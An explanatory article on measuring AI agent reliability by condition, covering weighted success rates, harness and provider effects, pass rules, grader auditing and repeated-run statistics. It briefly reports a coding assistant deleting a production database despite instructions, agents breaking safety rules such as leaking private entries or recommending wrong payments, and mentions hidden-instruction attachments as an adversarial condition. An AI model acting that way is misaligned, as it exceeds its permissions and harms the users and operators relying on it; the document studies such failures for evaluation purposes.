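# Conditional reliability profiles of AI agents: measuring performance by task type, load, ambiguity and adversarial input

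## Why one success rate does not describe an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Developers usually report an agent's performance as a single success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. A conditional reliability profile instead gives a separate success rate, with its uncertainty, for each named set of circumstances, such as refund requests with no booking number or booking changes while the payment service is slow.

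Suppose an airline uses such an agent for customer service, and a passenger writes in to ask for a refund. The language model cannot access the booking database by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the airline's policy as instructions and provides tools for looking up bookings and paying refunds. The harness also stores the conversation and carries out the actions the model chooses. A run is one attempt at one request, from the passenger's first message to the final state of the database.

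Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). One of them, τ-bench, is a customer-service simulation in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. To show what a single success rate leaves out, the researchers imagine an agent that gets the same refund question five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. If approval is correct, that agent succeeds 60% of the time, as does an agent that always succeeds on six requests in ten and always fails on the other four. An airline's staff could learn which requests the second agent gets wrong and take those over, but they couldn't do this with the first agent because any request might fail on any day.

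A success rate also counts every failure alike. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions not to. On a benchmark that scores only success and failure, such a deletion counts as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing a whole car under various driving conditions. The survey finds that task completion is still the main measure of agents, even though it sometimes gives little insight into why they fail.

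A condition is a property of the task, the request or the surroundings that someone can name before the run starts, such as a passenger wanting a refund, ambiguous wording or a booking tool that keeps timing out. A cell is one combination of conditions, such as refund requests with ambiguous wording and no faults. The task mix is the share of tasks that fall in each cell, in a test set or in live use. The reliability profile is the set of reliability estimates for all the cells, each with its uncertainty.

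### The average as a weighted sum

Write r_c for the agent's success rate in cell c, and w_c for the share of tasks that fall in that cell, so that the shares add up to 1. The overall success rate is

R = Σ w_c r_c

where the sum runs over all the cells. The rates r_c are properties of the agent, meaning the model together with its harness. The weights w_c are properties of the test, and whoever put the test together fixed them, often without meaning to. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, used only the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that earlier reviewers had verified. In a plain average over those tasks each one counts for 1/26, a little under 4%, however often real passengers make such a request.

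In an invented example, an airline is choosing between two agents and has sorted its test requests into routine and hard ones.

| | Routine | Hard | Overall, 80/20 mix | Overall, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 72.5% |
| Agent B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 82.5% |

With 80% routine requests, agent A scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% and agent B scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 80% = 84%. With an even split, A falls to 72.5% and B only to 82.5%. The ranking reverses because the mix of requests in the test changed, even though the agents did not.

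Agent A leads by 10 points on routine requests and trails by 30 on hard ones, so the two agents have the same overall success rate when 75% of requests are routine and 25% are hard. An airline whose true mix is close to that should not use the overall rate to choose between them, because a small error in its estimate of the mix would reverse the choice.

A reader cannot work out the separate success rates from the average, even if a vendor publishes both the 86% and the 80/20 mix of routine and hard requests. The agent might succeed on every routine request and only 30% of the hard ones, or on 82.5% of the routine requests and every hard one. Any pair of rates on the line between those two also gives 86%, and the airline would want to treat agents at the two ends very differently.

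The profile also shows which kinds of requests each agent fails. On 10,000 requests a month at the 80/20 mix, agent A fails 1,400 times and agent B 1,600 times, but 1,000 of A's failures are on hard requests, compared with 400 of B's. If a failed hard request costs the airline over a third more than a failed routine one, B's failures cost less in total, even though A has the higher success rate.

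If the airline can tell routine requests from hard ones when they arrive, it can use both agents, sending the routine requests to A and the hard ones to B. At the 80/20 mix, the combined success rate is 92%, higher than either agent's own rate. The airline could also send the hard requests to its staff. It couldn't identify either option from the two averages alone.

A single success rate is enough if the r_c are all about equal, because the weights then barely affect the sum. It is also enough to forecast total failures if the live mix matches the test mix. To calculate R for a new mix from the profile, the airline still has to assume that the hard requests in its inbox resemble the hard requests in the test. If the live ones are harder, R will be wrong even with correct weights. But the profile applies this assumption to each cell separately instead of to the whole test, so someone can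 check it.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers faced the weighting problem long before language models existed. John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs in the 1970s, described their solution, the operational profile, in a 1993 article. His later account for practitioners, StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, defines it as the complete set of a system's operations and their probabilities. His example is a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so that operation received 85 of the 500 test cases. Testers then adjust the frequencies for rare but critical operations.

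Musa observed that usage rates are mostly already known on the business side, from data on the previous release or from the business case that got the product approved. Where they aren't, one can estimate them. An airline with a few years of customer-service tickets has good data for this. Musa also holds that an inaccurate profile is far better than none, which seems plausible for deciding where to focus testing but less so for choosing between agents A and B at a mix close to 75/25. He reports that customer-reported problems with one AT&T switching system fell by a factor of ten, but that result reflects his whole method of reliability engineering, of which the operational profile is one part.

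Bell Labs' *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) gives older and more direct evidence that the mix matters. A large industrial system's reliability in beta testing differed from what its engineers had expected, and the paper attributes the difference to a different operational profile, which in the formula means they had used the wrong w_c.

So the operational profile contributed the weights and the practice of taking them from real use. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) adds a caution that matters for agents: a description of how people use a system has to include rare and exceptional uses as well as common ones. Despite the similar names, an operational profile describes how often each kind of task comes up, while a reliability profile describes how well the system does on each kind. Musa's method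 uses the operational profile to calculate a failure rate for the whole system, but does not go on to produce a reliability profile.

Nobody could show that a car would drive itself safely everywhere, so the makers of automated vehicles began to state where it would. An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, according to the definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering body SAE. The domain may restrict weather, geography, time of day or the type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

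Under the University of York's safety guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by putting itself into a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show enough safety within the conditions may have to narrow them further. The idea that a reliability claim holds only within limits, and that the system has to notice when it is crossing them, comes from this tradition. For the airline, that might mean an agent that handles refunds on single bookings and passes everything else to a person. However, an operational design domain only separates the conditions inside it from those outside, and doesn't give a separate success rate for each set of conditions inside it.

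Machine-learning researchers began to ask for separate rates in the late 2010s, after commercial face recognition turned out to make many more errors on some groups of people than on others. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every trained model. The card lists the model's intended and out-of-scope uses. It also breaks down results by groups of people, instruments (such as the camera that took the picture) and environment, with confidence intervals where possible. Their precedents included the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish, which give performance under different test conditions, and the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement since 1998 that clinical trial results be reported by age, race and gender.

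"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting performance for combinations of factors as well as for single factors. It illustrates the need with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black workers in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so neither group included Black women. Similarly, an agent may handle ambiguous requests and a slow booking system separately, yet fail when a passenger is vague and the system is slow.

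Mitchell and colleagues also recommend two evaluation sets, one that matches typical use and one made up of harder cases that would rarely appear in the first. In the weighted sum, the second set is used to estimate r_c for rare cells, and its own average is not meaningful. In practice, many model cards don't describe their evaluation data. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed some 32,000 cards and found that only 37.8% of completed evaluation sections discussed the data behind the evaluation. Without that information, a reader cannot reconstruct the weights.

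### Four kinds of condition

The conditions that matter for an agent are the type of task, the load, the clarity of the request, and adversarial input. Load covers demands on the agent or its infrastructure that do not change the task, such as a longer conversation history or a slower service. Adversarial input is material written to make the agent act against its user or operator, typically instructions hidden in a document the agent will read.

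| Kind of condition | Example for the airline's agent | What the airline can know before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Refund, booking change, cancellation | The category the passenger chose on the contact form |
| Load | Long conversation history, many tools, slow payment service | Length of the history, number of tools, current response times |
| Clarity of the request | No booking number, or a description that fits two bookings | Which fields are empty, how many bookings match |
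| Adversarial input | An attachment with hidden instructions to pay a stranger | Whether the agent will read text that outsiders wrote |

Rabanser and colleagues partly address this problem. They make tools fail at random, change data formats and reword instructions, then measure how each change affects accuracy over the whole benchmark, compared with normal conditions. They exclude adversarial attacks. Their "reliability profiles" are sets of twelve metrics for an agent, whereas a conditional profile splits such metrics by cell.

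The last column of the table reflects the rule that a condition counts only if someone can know it before the run starts. The airline has to decide whether to let the agent take the request, pass it to a person or ask the passenger for more detail, and it can use only what it knows at the time. In the invented example, sending hard requests to agent B works if "hard" means that the request involves more than one booking or asks for an exception to the fare rules. If "hard" means that agent A got it wrong, the airline can't identify a hard request until A has failed, and A's success rate on hard requests is zero by definition.

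Some splits break the rule less obviously. For example, most runs with more than thirty tool calls might fail. The harness could use this pattern to stop a run that goes on too long, but the number of calls can't be known from the request and is partly a result of the agent's own difficulties.

Adversarial input is difficult to account for. The tester knows which attachments contain hidden instructions, having put them there, but the airline does not. The airline can know whether a request will have the agent open attachments at all, and it can treat those requests as exposed to attack. It then needs two success rates for them, one with an attack and one without. To weight the two rates, it has to guess how likely people are to attack, because it can't work that out from its ticket archive.

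Conditions can also change during a run. A passenger who begins with a simple refund may mention a second booking ten minutes later, which moves the request into another cell. The vehicle engineers' duty of detection applies here too, so the agent or its harness has to detect the change and hand over if the new cell is outside what the airline permits.

The main objection to reliability profiles is that a sufficiently capable agent doesn't need one. Similarly, the specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* sets no limits on the domain of a "level 5" vehicle, which can drive everywhere. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never fails needs no profile, but reply that the frontier models of 2026 are still far from that on realistic agent benchmarks.

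## Fixing the system, the pass rule and the number of repeats

The success rates in a profile describe one agent, judged by one pass rule. Before testers divide the tasks into cells, they have to write down exactly what they are running and what counts as success. They also have to run each task several times, because a single run can't distinguish a task the agent always completes from one it completes half the time.

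### What belongs to the agent

A profile applies to a whole configuration, meaning the model plus every setting and piece of software that can change what it does. For the airline's customer-service agent, the record might look like this:

| Part | What the airline would write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release, since a vendor may put a new model behind an old product name |
| Harness | Its version number, the instructions it gives the model, and how it shortens long conversations |
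| Tools | Which tools the agent has and what each one returns |
| Permissions | Whether the agent can pay a refund or only propose one to a member of staff |
| Reasoning effort | The setting for how much the model reasons before it acts |
| Model provider | The company whose servers run the model, and the interface the harness uses to reach it |

Version numbers matter because the software changes quickly. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, upgraded its harness for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade come from different configurations. The test set needs a version too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on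 the 484 that work on its machines, and Liu and Han used 492.

The provider is the easiest part of the system to overlook. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and changed only the company serving the model. Every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The intermediary OpenRouter didn't pass the correct effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers also served new models noticeably less well than established ones.

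In that experiment, Epoch AI allowed up to three retries and then counted a failed call as a wrong answer. This rule is unfair for comparing models, and Epoch AI doesn't use it for its published scores. But it is the right rule for the airline, because a passenger whose refund fails doesn't care whether the model or the server was at fault.

The interface can affect a model's score as much as the company behind it. Epoch AI reports that the developer MiniMax claims its model scores 23 points higher on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

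Effort settings have large effects in some models and small ones in others. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four people from a folder of 180 messages, bookings and receipts. They ran the models in five harnesses at three effort levels, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 53,100 runs after leaving out one pairing of model and harness because the harness could not guarantee which provider would serve the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest effort and 48.9% at its highest, while Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. A record needs more than the name of the effort level. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) requested "high" effort in every harness they tested, but warn that the same label may not produce the same amount of thinking in each.

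### How much the harness matters

Epoch AI found that changing the harness, which it calls the scaffold, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a larger gap for the model Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other over ten runs of the whole benchmark in each.

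Liu and Han object that most harness comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once, even though the same pairing gets a different score when it is run again. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Averaged over the seven models, no harness led another by more than 1.5 points.

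The exceptions were particular pairs of harness and model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, whose answers hit a length limit that OpenCode does not work around. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the other harnesses.

ShellBench shows much the same pattern. Averaged over the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2%. Yet each of the three best models came first, or tied for first, in at least one of them:

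| Pass rate | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |

Many of these leads are too small to be meaningful. The standard deviation between repeated attempts was typically 2 points, so Sol's 0.6-point lead over Astra in OpenClaw could easily be chance. Fable's 7.6-point lead over Astra in Claude Code is much harder to attribute to chance.

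Koc and colleagues calculate that the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness, taken alone, for 0.36%. But that comparison includes some very weak models. Among the five best models, the ones a buyer would consider, the shares are 65.6% for the model and 16.5% for the harness.

Li and colleagues found the largest reversal. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra completed 31, but in the Pi harness, Claude completed 19 and Astra completed 38. The study scored one run per task, so a rerun might erase Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands, but it probably wouldn't erase the 24-task swing between harnesses. The swing occurred partly because Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs across two benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. Astra mostly set its own time limits,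 so it did well with little help from the harness.

A model's best harness is not always its vendor's own. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, made by Anthropic, was Claude's best harness on two of three benchmarks, while OpenAI's Codex was never the best for Astra.

Changing the harness doesn't always change how models rank. In *Beyond Final Scores*, a 2026 evaluation of agents on long research tasks, three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. The best score out of three attempts barely changed between settings, but the average changed more, which suggests the harness mainly affected the agents' consistency.

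How an agent gets a written policy may affect how well it complies. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. One Qwen model had the highest compliance of the four (93.6%) when the harness added a reviewer, but the lowest (82.1%) when it had to search for the policy. This is a reason for the airline to test its own setup, although the evidence that harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

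Two harnesses with similar totals can also fail on different cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran one model three times per case in each of two harnesses and counted a case as passed if at least two runs succeeded. The results differed on 134 of 570 cases, with 75 passing only in the first harness and 59 only in the second. In another comparison, changing the harness for the model GLM left its failure rate almost the same, but many failures changed from acting too early to not acting at all. For the airline, acting too early could mean refunding someone who isn't entitled to it, and not acting could leave a passenger waiting.

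The airline should therefore test the exact pairing it plans to use. If it is considering a new harness, it should also rerun the old one to see how much the results change without a switch.

### The pass rule

A pass rule classifies the outcome of a run as a success or a failure. When the agent's job is to change records, a program can compare the final records with the correct ones, as τ-bench does with its airline database. The same final records always get the same result. But checking only the database would miss the error when an agent pays the right refund but tells the passenger the wrong amount.

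Many tasks produce output that a program can't easily check, such as a letter or a recommendation, so testers usually use a second language model as a judge. In ShellBench, a program graded ten tasks and a judge graded the other 90, using a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task. The judge opened the files the agent had produced and graded one criterion at a time.

A run passes in ShellBench only if it meets every criterion. Under partial credit, a run instead earns a share of the points for the parts it gets right. Partial credit gives more information about long tasks, but an average of partial scores doesn't separate how often an agent succeeds from how far it usually gets. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that one task's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs from identical starting points. Partial credit is also a poor guide when half-finished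 work does damage. A refund agent that cancels the booking and then fails to pay the passenger has completed half of its steps but left the passenger worse off.

Some benchmarks give partial credit and count a run as a pass if its score reaches a threshold. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.75. It found that the ranking of models changed little for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 but changed more at the extremes. The rankings at 0.75 and 0.90 had a rank correlation of 0.74. Where the threshold is arbitrary, testers can repeat this check without any new runs.

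All-or-nothing rules become stricter as the number of criteria grows. An agent that meets each criterion 94% of the time would pass 94% of tasks with one criterion but, if its failures were independent, only 61% of tasks with eight. If a profile compares refunds, judged on three criteria, with complaints, judged on ten, the difference in pass rates may partly reflect the number of criteria.

A single criterion can also cause most of a task's failures. ShellBench's restaurant task asks the agent to recommend a place and name the files it relied on. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the required files. These are real failures because the request asked for the files, but a user would hardly consider them as serious as a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

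Koc and colleagues rescored the same work without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and the harness Codex moved from fourth place to first. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that the leading harness for the model Kimi depended on the criterion, with one ahead on task outcomes and another on whether runs were operationally valid. The airline should decide which criteria are essential before it sees any results, or it may choose the rule that makes its favorite look best. It should also keep the result for each criterion so that it can rescore the runs later.

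### Safety criteria

More than half of ShellBench's criteria, 381 of 721, concern safety. For example, the agent must not reveal a private calendar entry when it replies to a clinic. A run must meet every criterion to pass, so a safety failure fails the run even if the work is correct. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% broke a safety criterion.

A combined pass rate hides this, so testers should also report the share of runs with a safety failure. In ShellBench, that share was 15.7% across all runs, and by model it ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fourth on pass rate but broke a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs.

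These figures include omissions as well as harmful acts. Among the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that attempts failed most often required a plan to cover a child's school pickup. The failure rate was 79.5%, and some attempts perhaps failed only because the answer never mentioned the pickup. Runs that produced no files could also fail safety criteria. Muse Wonder Full produced no files in 18.9% of its runs in Claude Code, which helps explain its safety failure rate of 26.0% there. Excluding all runs without files, the five harnesses' average safety failure rates are between 14.3% and 14.7%.

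Other failures are what most people would call unsafe. On a freight-billing task, for example, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. The airline can separate these from other failures by writing its safety criteria as forbidden actions, such as paying anyone other than the original cardholder, and checking the payment records for them. An agent that does nothing would then pass on safety and fail on correctness.

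### Auditing the grader

A judge that makes mistakes does more than add noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the true pass rate θ and the pass rate p that the judge reports:

p = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of good runs the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of bad runs it fails. The first term counts good runs correctly passed, and the second counts bad runs wrongly passed.

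The judge's error matters for a profile because it varies by cell. For example, a hypothetical judge might pass 92% of good runs and fail 84% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds on 90% of routine requests, its measured pass rate is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 84.4%. If it succeeds on 30% of hard requests, its measured pass rate is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 38.8%. The measured rate is too low for routine requests and too high for hard ones, which shrinks the true gap of 60 points to about 46.

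Solving the formula for the true rate gives θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from a sample of runs graded by both people and the judge. It also gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both that sample and the test. The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every cell. This may not hold if vague requests are harder to grade than clear ones, so the sample should cover every important cell.

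ShellBench shows why auditing the judge is worthwhile. Its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also a contestant. Human graders checked a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with them on 250 of 278 (89.9%). Its passes were more reliable than its fails, with the graders confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. On safety criteria they confirmed 10 of 17 fails, so some of the safety failures above are probably the judge's mistakes, though the sample is small.

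Agreement on single criteria is a poor guide to agreement on whole tasks, because one wrong verdict can fail a good run. When the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received at least one pass and one fail.

The audit also provides little evidence about whether Sol favors its own work, because Koc and colleagues chose the sample by type of criterion and by verdict. Sol finished 1.1 points behind the winner, and a slight bias in either direction could have changed its position. A judge from outside the contest would avoid the problem. Otherwise, people could grade a separate sample for each contestant.

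Human labels can also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the estimates of q₁ and q₀ then measure agreement with the human graders rather than correctness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adjusted for such errors when it studied whether the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified was too lenient. It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR reported the AI's results relative to 68% instead of 100%. An airline could do the same by mixing earlier refunds that it knows were correct into the cases its staff review.

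### Repeating each task

Agents give different results on identical tasks even when testers try to prevent it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 setups, 60,000 task runs in all. Within a setup, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero did not help, because the servers' arithmetic still varies slightly.

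Small differences then grow. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (pieces of words), then planned to "search" for some code in one run and to "check" it in the other. The two runs issued different first commands, and only one run fixed the bug.

Two measures describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a task has a true success chance ρ and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k is ρ^k. Nobody knows ρ, so testers estimate both from c successes in n runs:

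pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction in the first formula is the share of those picks that contain only failures, and the second formula gives the share that contain only successes. Testers need at least k runs of each task.

The agent in the earlier comparison that answered the same refund question correctly in three of five runs has a pass^3 of 10%, because only one of the ten ways to pick three runs contains no failure. Its pass@3 is 100%, because it failed only twice, so any three runs include a success. The other agent in that comparison always succeeds on six requests in ten and always fails on the rest, so both measures are 60%.

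Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that cubing the observed rate, which gives 0.6³ = 21.6% for the first agent, overstates pass^k on average because it treats a run that has already been counted as a new one. Testers should also calculate the measure for each task first and then average over tasks, because cubing the second agent's overall 60% would again give 21.6%, when its true pass^k is 60%.

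Milletarì and Kundu warn that when a task succeeds in every run or in none, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, as though the result were certain. But a task with a 37% chance of success on each run passes three runs out of three about 5% of the time.

More repeats can't replace more tasks, either. With M tasks and N runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average pass rate is

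v / M + q / (N M)

where v is the variance of the true success chances between tasks and q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the noise in a single run. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make the result look about three times as precise as it was.

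The first term disappears if testers only want to compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks. Even then, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of SWE-bench Verified per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

### Always, never and sometimes

ShellBench reports a pass rate of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Koc and colleagues calculated these over every combination of task, harness and effort level, with three attempts at each, so "task" below means a task in one harness at one effort level.

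Astra passed 48.8% of tasks on all three attempts, 24.9% on none and the other 26.3% once or twice. Its overall pass rate of 62.5% implies that it passed about 15% of tasks twice and about 11% once. If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task and the attempts were independent, it would pass 0.625³ = 24.4% of tasks all three times and 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7% at least once. The real figures, 48.8% and 75.1%, are much closer together, which means that its chances differ greatly from task to task.

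Three attempts sort the tasks only roughly. A task with an 80% chance of success passes all three attempts about half the time, so some of the tasks that always passed would eventually fail with more attempts. The judge's inconsistency can cause the opposite error, making a steady agent look erratic.

The airline also cannot use such groups as the cells of its profile, because it learns which group a request belongs to only by running the request several times. It can instead look for features that the tasks in a group share, such as a second booking or a missing receipt.

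Tasks that the agent always passes are candidates for it to do alone, once more runs confirm the result. The number of extra runs needed depends on how serious a failure would be.

Running the agent again on tasks that never pass wastes money, so someone has to read the records of the failed runs to find the cause. The agent may lack a tool or a permission, the task may be too hard for the model, or the pass rule may be wrong. Some of these failures are easy to fix. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in Codex only because it didn't name its sources, but this happened in just one of nine attempts in OpenClaw, so adding a line to the harness's instructions might fix the problem. Until the airline finds a fix, its staff should handle the requests that never pass.

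When an agent passes a task only some of the time, a second attempt helps only if a failure can be detected and undone. A coding agent can run the project's tests and discard a bad change, so pass@3 is a reasonable guide to what it can deliver. A refund agent can't take back a payment to the wrong person, so the airline should use pass^3.

The alternative is to make the agent more consistent. Astra's pass^3 was 54.7% in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code, so changing the harness may be enough. Training can also help. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that the training made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do, and taught it few new ones.

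## Measuring consistency, confidence and severity as well as success

Repeated runs show how often an agent succeeds on a task and whether it succeeds every time, but not whether it copes when a tool fails, whether it can tell that it has made a mistake, or how much damage the mistake does. Rabanser and colleagues developed twelve metrics to cover these properties, grouped under four dimensions that recur in the safety practices of aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries.

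The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 verified τ-bench tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and that have short, checkable answers. They used one harness for each benchmark, so the scores apply to each model combined with that harness.

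According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. To vary the conditions, the researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, reword each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2 and changed data formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. When an agent finished a task, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

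| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action frequency | Whether the runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail |
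| | Environment | The same, when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Rewording | The same, when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these in one number |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent breaks no rule |
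| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it uses only the Brier score for predictability. Safety has a separate score.

### Consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

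(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. An agent that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on that task. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

The formula replaces a faulty one. The first version gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard. The score was therefore just the share of unanimous tasks. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on that version, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Those aren't comparable with the final scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87 across the two benchmarks.

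The new formula still overstates consistency when there are few runs. Five runs can't split evenly, so even an agent whose success is a coin flip never scores 0. If p is the true chance of success on a task and K is the number of runs, the score is on average

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The first term is the true consistency. The second arises because p̂ varies by chance around p, with variance p(1 − p)/K. Doubling p̂ multiplies that variance by four, and squaring the result adds its variance to the average. For an agent that succeeds half the time, measured over five runs, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.2.

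Researchers at Princeton University defend the formula by saying it should describe the runs they observed, not estimate a wider population of runs. That is fine for a record of a test, but an airline that wants to know how its agent will behave next month should replace the average score C with (KC − 1)/(K − 1), which removes the bias.

The correction depends on K, the number of runs per task, and the sources seem to differ on it. The paper describes five runs per task, but the dashboard's τ-bench figures fit three. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5%, which is 62 out of 78, or 26 tasks with three runs each. Five runs each would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. The outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs if 21 tasks had the same result every time and five split two to one. With three runs,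 a coin-flip agent scores 0.33 on average, and the correction reduces GPT-5.5's 0.829 to 0.74.

Outcome consistency is meaningful only alongside the success rate, because an agent can also score well by failing consistently. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the oldest model in the study has an outcome consistency of 0.761 and a success rate of 20.5% on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeds three times as often, but its outcome consistency is only slightly higher, at 0.795. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the least accurate agent on that benchmark succeeds in 12.9% of runs and ties for the highest outcome consistency.

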